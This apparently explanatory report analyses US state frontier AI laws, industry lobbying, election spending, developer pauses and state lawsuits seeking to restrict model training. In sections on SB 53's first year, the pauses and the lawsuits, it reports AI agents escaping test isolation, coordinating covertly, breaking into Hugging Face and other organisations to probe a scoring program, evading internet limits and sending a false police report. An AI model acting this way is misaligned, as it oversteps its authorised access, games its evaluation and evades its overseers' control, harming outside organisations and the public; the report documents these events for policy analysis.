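Companies seem to want such a trade. When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised it but said that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", KQED reports. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, disliked the law because it regulated how companies develop AI, and he too wanted the federal government to lead, according to Lima-Strong. Schruers said in December that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not "preemption for its own sake".

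At first, though, the industry's allies in Congress tried to get uniformity for almost nothing. In 2025 they put a freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. Wiener told The New Republic that the idea was like "Night of the Living Dead", because it kept coming back. By 2026 the FRONTIER Act offered something closer to a bargain. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, the same subjects as the state laws, and in its original form it would have stopped states from adding duties of their own on them. (Its 10^26 line is no sign that Congress copied the states, since Biden's order used it first.)

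The trade has a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to slow AI down, because the industry wants it to stop states from adding duties, and those added duties are the ones that might delay a model. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a similar freeze in June. Butler prefers a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and displaces state rules only where the two directly conflict. States would keep their powers, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want, so they would have less reason to agree.

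### Money for and against state AI legislators

Both sides of the argument over federal preemption spent heavily on the 2026 elections. They worked mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on a race as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes what each network wants. The donors come from Stan's account and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

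| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million that its Public First Action arm raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
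| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Those sums total at least $117 million, while Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker that Stan cites, counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future's better record means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

The most expensive fight over a state legislator was Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Public First's network provided over $13 million of the money spent for him, or about $15 million according to later reports. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by roughly 35% to 39%.

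Leading the Future probably meant Bores's defeat as a warning to other state legislators, but he had started as the underdog. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may even have helped him by making him famous. The industry's donors defeated the author of RAISE, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved. Brockman then backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected.

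Other legislators who wrote state AI laws did better. L.A. Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat even though she had endorsed his opponent. Public First Action spent more than $3 million supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

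Nearly all the reported money went to federal races, so the risk to a legislator who sponsors a frontier bill and stays in state politics is unclear. One such legislator, Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House called his bill "unfixable". He joins the state senate, where the bill died, in January.

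## Have the state laws now on the books slowed anyone?

Three states have enacted laws written for frontier developers, but by early December 2026 only California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was in force. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, and Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Companies may already be preparing for those two laws, but SB 53 is the only one a developer could have violated so far.

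### What the laws require

The three laws share much of their wording: California's act, copied in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each uses the 10^26 threshold and puts most of its duties on developers above the $500 million revenue line.

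A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The laws define these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does when a model has them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house.

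The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. It may release the model whatever the results, unless its own framework forbids that. It also sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

Governor Newsom signed two more California AI laws on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

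| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | AI assessors and auditors |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statement | All of those, plus a yearly independent audit | Standards for assessors; a public register of auditors |
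| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None for developers that stay out |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial regulator for disclosure statements | Attorney general; emergency agency for disclosure statements | Government Operations Agency runs the schemes |
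| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | SB 813 on January 1, 2027, with the agency's work due by 2028; register due by 2029 |
| Can a federal rule stand in? | For incident reporting | For incident reporting | For the whole act | No such clause for developers |

The fines in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model still has to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

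Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that only Illinois requires audits and that New York has no whistleblower provisions. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on its findings. But it doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the audit report before releasing a model.

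### Can any of these laws stop a model?

None of the state laws lets an official halt a training run or block a release because a model is dangerous. The closest is New York's requirement that a large developer have a disclosure statement on file to work on a frontier model in the state. Illinois copied the rule and its $1,000-a-day penalty, but requires renewal every year instead of every two years.

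SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that those employees can sue the company, whereas New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. All three laws leave the state's other legal powers intact, so an attorney general who wants to stop a model would have to use those powers. Another law firm, Akerman, considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use a breach of SB 315 to support a claim under general consumer protection law.

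The duty most likely to delay a model is the developer's duty to follow its own framework. If the developer promises certain safeguards before release in that framework, releasing the model without them becomes a violation. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 only requires it to publish a material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might also advise the developer to make fewer specific promises, now that breaking one can lead to a fine.

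All three laws also allow federal rules to replace state ones in some cases. In California and New York, a developer can follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state agency has designated the federal rule as at least roughly as strict. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its entire act if the rule also required independent audits. The White House Accord would not qualify, because none of its four layers covers reporting incidents to a government. Under the Illinois clause, a company that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks Illinois law. Akerman points out that the state's attorney general could then enforce federal requirements that the federal government had decided not to enforce.

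### SB 53's first year

Developers produced the frameworks easily. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had theirs, and Meta and xAI had each published one before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025.

Transparency reports were a less settled practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. SB 53 would now forbid a company from releasing a frontier model first and publishing the report later, so a company whose report isn't ready could have to delay a release by a few days.

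In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that, under OpenAI's framework, that classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed this, Fortune reported, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

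Both readings depended on a sentence that OpenAI had written. A company that drafts its own rule can usually give a plausible account of what it meant, and an attorney general who disagrees has to persuade a judge. SB 53 also gave nobody the power to take the model off the market.

Outsiders can see little of the law's enforcement. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish even an anonymous count of them until 2027. Attorneys general don't usually confirm or deny investigations. But outsiders would see a fine, because the attorney general can collect one only by suing.

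SB 53 may not have covered the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

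Nobody died, so most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" does not apply. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents evaded their isolation without deceiving anyone, and a prosecutor could argue the opposite. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

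### How large are the fines?

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The $3 million fine that New York and Illinois can impose for a repeat violation equals about 80 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

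An attorney general could allege several violations at once, and SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or many. But even the maximum penalties for 100 violations would total less than two days' revenue.

Executives care about more than the fine. A court finding that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk would worry its customers and investors, and might help other plaintiffs suing it. That prospect could make a developer report more carefully, but it gives the company less reason to postpone a model whose risks it has described accurately.

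### Why did developers support these laws?

Anthropic and Meta had welcomed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature, where only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Supporting the bill was a big change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Akerman reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws.

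Other parts of the industry opposed the Illinois bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote asking them to reject it. Its chief executive complained of "untested auditors in a regulatory regime that’s all liability and no standards". The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

The charitable explanation for the developers' support is that the laws require what responsible companies already do. This explanation fits the framework requirements well and the transparency report requirements fairly well. It also explains why a company would want such a law, since a developer that already pays for safety work gains if its competitors have to pay too. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that SB 315 would set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet".

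Critics suspect that developers back mild laws to avoid strict ones. RAISE is some evidence for this, since Andrews attributes its weakening to industry pressure. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law even though it included an audit requirement that California and New York had left out.

Both explanations can be true, since a law may match a company's practice partly because the company's lobbyists got other requirements removed. Developers' responses to two proposals in the New York State Senate would help to distinguish the explanations. One proposal would require a yearly outside check much like the Illinois audit. The other would have regulators set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, so that a company could no longer decide how good its framework had to be. A developer that objects only to paperwork and inconsistent rules should be able to accept minimum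 standards, while one that wants to keep control of its release decisions will probably oppose them.

For the question of delay, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Companies rarely campaign for laws that they expect to hold up their own products. (They might accept a delay that held up every competitor equally, so their support is not proof that a law is harmless to them.)

The Illinois audit may still take up more of a developer's time than its supporters expect. Akerman notes that AI safety auditing has no widely recognised certification or licensing. A shortage of auditors could make the checks late or shallow, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 may help by establishing who is qualified. Even with qualified auditors, independence will be hard to secure. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging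 Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers.

### Did progress slow after January 2026?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, and SB 53 was in force for eight of those 13 months. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 estimate, which covered the previous two years, was 14.

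These figures show no obvious slowdown and probably rule out a drastic one, but we can't tell from them whether SB 53 caused a small delay. At 15 points a year, a one-week delay would lower the index by about 0.3 points. Epoch's tables give OpenAI's o1 model 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in another, a difference equal to about ten days of progress. Even a 60-day delay would lower the index by only two and a half points, which could easily go unnoticed among a handful of irregular releases.

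There is also no similar group to compare the result with, because the leading American developers all came under SB 53 on the same day. Developers had planned some of 2026's models, and bought the chips for them, before Newsom signed the law. Spending on data centres rose steeply in the same months, and AI systems did more of the work of developing new AI systems. If these changes would otherwise have sped up progress, the law could have slowed it and still left the index looking normal.

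The index also measures models after their developers make them available for testing, so a company could keep a stronger model in-house for months without affecting the index.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Frontier developers did stop some work in 2026. OpenAI described several of its pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India reported further details:

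| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework |
| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack |
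| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| By September 25 | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot |
| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

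Accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to the chatbot incident of September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the company was reacting to what its own systems had done.

Several of these pauses interrupted training, so they slowed development as well as release, at least for a while. No state frontier law has been shown to do the same. The reported reasons for the pauses were security failures and the models' behaviour, not duties under state law.

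State law could still have played a part in the first pause, but OpenAI would probably have paused without it. Since April 2025, the company's framework has promised safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model at the Critical level. SB 53, which Newsom signed five months later, made that promise a legal duty, so continuing with Astra without the safeguards might have been unlawful as well as reckless. But the law added a fine of at most $1 million, and OpenAI had much stronger reasons to stop, since its agents had just attacked another business.

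By then, some state attorneys general were asking courts to restrict training, and a company facing such a case has good reason to look careful. Fear of a court order may have influenced executives more than SB 53 did, although OpenAI and Anthropic did not include that fear in their stated reasons.

### Effects that would be harder to see

SB 53 might slow developers by revealing information that could support lawsuits. A plaintiff can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Employees can also report confidentially to California's attorney general, which might lead to a lawsuit the state would not otherwise have brought. The law protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

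The laws may also slow developers by making their staff more cautious. Someone has to approve each transparency report, and a large developer can be fined for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A manager who is unsure about a test result may ask for another week of testing before approving the report. Such delays could be common without outsiders noticing, or they could be rare because the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

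From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports. The figures will be anonymous and combined across companies, so they may show how often developers and their staff raise concerns, but not whether any concern delayed a particular model.

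## Can a state's lawsuit stop a company training new models?

None of the state frontier laws lets an official halt a training run, so plaintiffs who want to stop one rely on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The older laws don't mention AI, but they let a judge forbid harmful conduct, which could delay a developer far more than a $1 million fine. Between September and November 2026, nine states and a group of nonprofits asked courts for orders restricting the development of new models. By early December, no court was known to have issued such an order.

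### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in state court in Highlands County. Most of the complaint is about people who use ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot has addicted teenagers, encouraged self-harm and given advice on violence, while OpenAI assured the public that it was safe. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

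Uthmeier's June complaint sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders against misleading the public and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. It did not ask for a ban on new models. He first asked for limits on development on September 28, in a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six orders he sought. One would stop OpenAI from developing "any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval", and another would stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

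Uthmeier pointed out that Altman had called for slower development, and wrote that OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". This is more effective as rhetoric than as a legal argument, because Altman wanted the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI can support that without agreeing to stop alone.

OpenAI's first defence was to move the case to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), after the dispute had taken up most of the summer. When Florida then filed its motion, OpenAI said publicly that it had already paused training its most capable models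 and would resume once it was confident in its safeguards. It also wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending on November 12 (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

The pause helps OpenAI because judges are reluctant to forbid something a company has stopped doing. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether to restart, and Florida wants an outsider to make that decision.

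Florida may also have to amend its complaint, which predates the Hugging Face attack by six weeks, because courts don't usually grant orders that go well beyond the complaint. The wording of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is a bigger obstacle. The Act covers "trade or commerce", which means advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Training a model that no customer can use yet doesn't obviously fit any of those words. Uthmeier's best reply is probably that his complaint already lists designing a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice, and that design starts with training. That reply works better for a model OpenAI plans to sell than for one it keeps in-house. His public nuisance claim doesn't depend on the definition of trade.

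### Eight more states sue

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes complaints much like Florida's. The attorneys general, from both parties, allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives harmful medical advice and helps people plan violence. They claim OpenAI broke consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said "we are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

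Among other things, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The facts they allege give this request little support. A chatbot flattering a troubled teenager does not involve self-improvement, and a judge who accepted that allegation in full could order parental controls without restricting research. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the complaints also mention cybersecurity incidents, which are more relevant to the request. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company had added protections for young users, but he did not address self-improving models in the remarks Mint reports.

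The states are suing in eight courts, which gives them eight chances to win the order. If, for illustration, each judge had a 5% chance of granting it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would grant it would be about 34%. In reality the judges will read each other's decisions, so an early win or loss would make the same result more likely in the other courts. As of December 4, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the suits in terms of the states' allegations. Iowa and Kansas will have new attorneys general from January, who could press the demand about self-improving models or drop it.

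### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

The nonprofits' suit, filed on November 12 in San Francisco Superior Court, is the broadest. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and their only legal claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law.

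Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first describes incidents, including ones in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites statements by the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's registration statement for its share listing, in which the company warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

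Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit in the same court, but only against OpenAI, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. He says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Pusateri objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

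| Plaintiff | Who is sued | Legal claims | What the plaintiff wants done about development | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices, nuisance, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation | No new models without outside guardrails and approval | Motion pending in mid-November |
| Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Consumer protection, nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure alignment | No known ruling |
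| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business | Unfair competition | No further development of the most advanced models | No known ruling |
| California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, nuisance | An end to the unsafe practices it alleges | No known ruling |

Bonta has more information about OpenAI than any of the other plaintiffs, yet accounts of his suit don't mention a request to ban training. He may doubt that a court would order a ban. He also has to think about the state's budget. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that venture investors put $366 billion into the state's AI industry in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. But his narrower request could still delay a model. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing dangerous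 agents without proper isolation, and the company needed three months to set up that isolation, some work that depends on those tests would have to wait.

The financial penalties are unlikely to persuade OpenAI to delay training new models. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted once against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The state could ask for far more by counting every Californian who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, and the judge would have to decide which count was fair.

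### What the plaintiffs have to prove in California

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and one of the three is enough. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and unfair, under the test that many courts use, if the harm it does outweighs its usefulness. (California courts have never settled on a single test of unfairness.)

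What a plaintiff proves affects the order it can get, because a judge should fit the order to the wrong. If OpenAI deceived people about its safety testing, the natural remedy is to make it stop making the misleading statements or correct them. OpenAI could then publish a frank warning and continue training. To justify a ban on training, a plaintiff needs to show that the training itself is unlawful or unfair.

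Computer crime laws may be hard to use against OpenAI, even though the agents broke into other companies' systems. These laws generally punish someone who knowingly gains access without permission, and OpenAI can answer that none of its employees knew. A public nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it depends less on what the company intended. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health, or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and also unreasonable, which again means weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

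Nuisance law began with problems like blocked roads and foul smells, but California courts have extended it much further. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment requiring three companies to pay to clean up old houses because they had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was poisonous. That case helps Bonta, who says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous when it tested them. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought nuisance law should not regulate the sale of products.

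Bonta can sue under both laws without showing that California lost anything. But since 2004, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits have had to show under the Unfair Competition Law that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by holding that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy it objected to. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that spent part of 2026 helping parents or schools deal with AI products might qualify, but it would also have to link that work to the development of frontier models, and not just to chatbots already on sale.

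A private plaintiff who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered a different kind of injury from everyone else, which would be hard to show for human extinction. This may be why the nonprofits sued only for unfair competition and treated the nuisance as the unfair practice. The companies will probably argue that this approach evades a rule the legislature wrote on purpose.

### Getting an order before trial

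A trial could easily be two years away, and a company that trains a new model every six months would train four more in that time. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, is therefore the court order that matters most for slowing development. A judge can grant one within weeks, based on written evidence and perhaps a short hearing.

California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger case can make up for less urgent harm, and more urgent harm for a weaker case, but a plaintiff with no real chance of winning can't get an injunction before trial. State officials have an advantage under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of the state's Supreme Court. If a public body shows that it will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes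 that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the presumption no longer applies and the judge compares the actual harms. A frontier developer could probably show that halting its training would cause such harm.

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, no other adequate remedy, and a benefit to the public. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Uthmeier argues the state need not prove irreparable harm. Florida courts have accepted this argument in some cases where a statute lets the state seek an injunction. If the Highlands County judge agrees, Uthmeier can focus on whether OpenAI broke the law and would not have to prove that catastrophe is close.

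Unlike the state, private plaintiffs in California also have to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the court later decides it should not have granted the preliminary injunction. Suppose a judge thought a six-month halt might cost the five companies $5 billion and set the bond at that amount. Even if an insurer charged only 1% for the bond, the nonprofits would owe $50 million, which might deter them from seeking an order before trial.

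To get a permanent injunction, the plaintiff has to win the case and convince the judge that the conduct is likely to continue or happen again. More than 80 losses of control would be good evidence of that. OpenAI would answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards, and the judge would have to decide whether they will hold.

The company would certainly appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a company to do something, but usually not one that only forbids something. A simple ban on training could therefore stay in force during the appeal unless a higher court suspended it, while an order to submit new models to an outside approver might be suspended automatically. The two sides would dispute which kind of order the court had issued, because that could decide whether the company lost any time.

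### How would a judge define a ban on training?

A company can be punished for breaking an order only if the order was clear, and the orders requested so far are not. Florida's phrase "any artificial intelligence models" literally covers a small spam filter as well as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The eight states' condition is vaguer. No accepted test can show that a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. If "ensure" means guarantee, the order would be a permanent ban. If it means that OpenAI must produce decent evidence, someone has to decide how much is enough. "Self-improving" is also unclear, because developers already use their models to write code for the next ones. A judge could read it to cover most of OpenAI's current research, or only a system that retrains itself without human involvement.

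A judge who wanted something enforceable would have a few options:

- Forbid any training run above a set amount of computation. The 10^26 line is already in California law, and a company's chip use is fairly easy to audit. The order would also have to cover further training of existing models, or the company could call each new model an update.
- Forbid training unless the company has specified safeguards in place, such as isolated test environments and constant monitoring. This fits the Hugging Face facts best, and the delay would last only as long as the company took to comply.
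- Forbid training until an outside expert approves, as Florida wants. The expert would then have most of the power, and the judge would need to say who it is and what it should look for.

The last two options require someone who understands the technology to check compliance, and courts have arranged this before. The 2002 judgment settling Microsoft's antitrust case with the federal government and several states created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code and staff. The committee operated for nearly nine years. Monitoring a training run would be harder in one respect, because the experts would have to predict what an unfinished model might do, whereas the Microsoft committee could examine code that already existed.

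The statutory penalty for violating an injunction is small. A company that deliberately violates one issued under California's Unfair Competition Law owes the state up to $6,000 a day, or up to $720,000 over a four-month training run. But judges can also jail people for contempt, and that threat would deter most executives from continuing a training run in violation of an injunction.

### Is the harm too speculative?

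Judges don't usually stop an activity because it might go wrong. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to block the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case. One of the men appealed, and the appeals court found his fear too speculative to give him the right to sue.

The AI plaintiffs have better evidence than the collider plaintiff did. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, but some of the people building frontier models say publicly that their products could kill everyone. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

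Still, the executives' statements do not prove what a court needs to know about the particular training run that the plaintiffs want to stop. Amodei's 25% is an estimate for the whole future of AI. The nonprofits also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". A man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii used the same remark, but conceded in todayheadline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking.

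The plaintiffs' argument is much stronger on the break-ins, which happened and are likely to happen again. But they are asking for a huge order on the basis of modest proven harm. A judge could accept every allegation about agents escaping from tests and conclude that OpenAI needs better test environments. To get a ban on training, the plaintiffs have to show that no developer can contain these models reliably. The nonprofits do allege that the companies have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". OpenAI gave them some support in November, when it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If any part of the case for a training ban succeeds, it will probably be this one.

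### Should legislatures decide instead?

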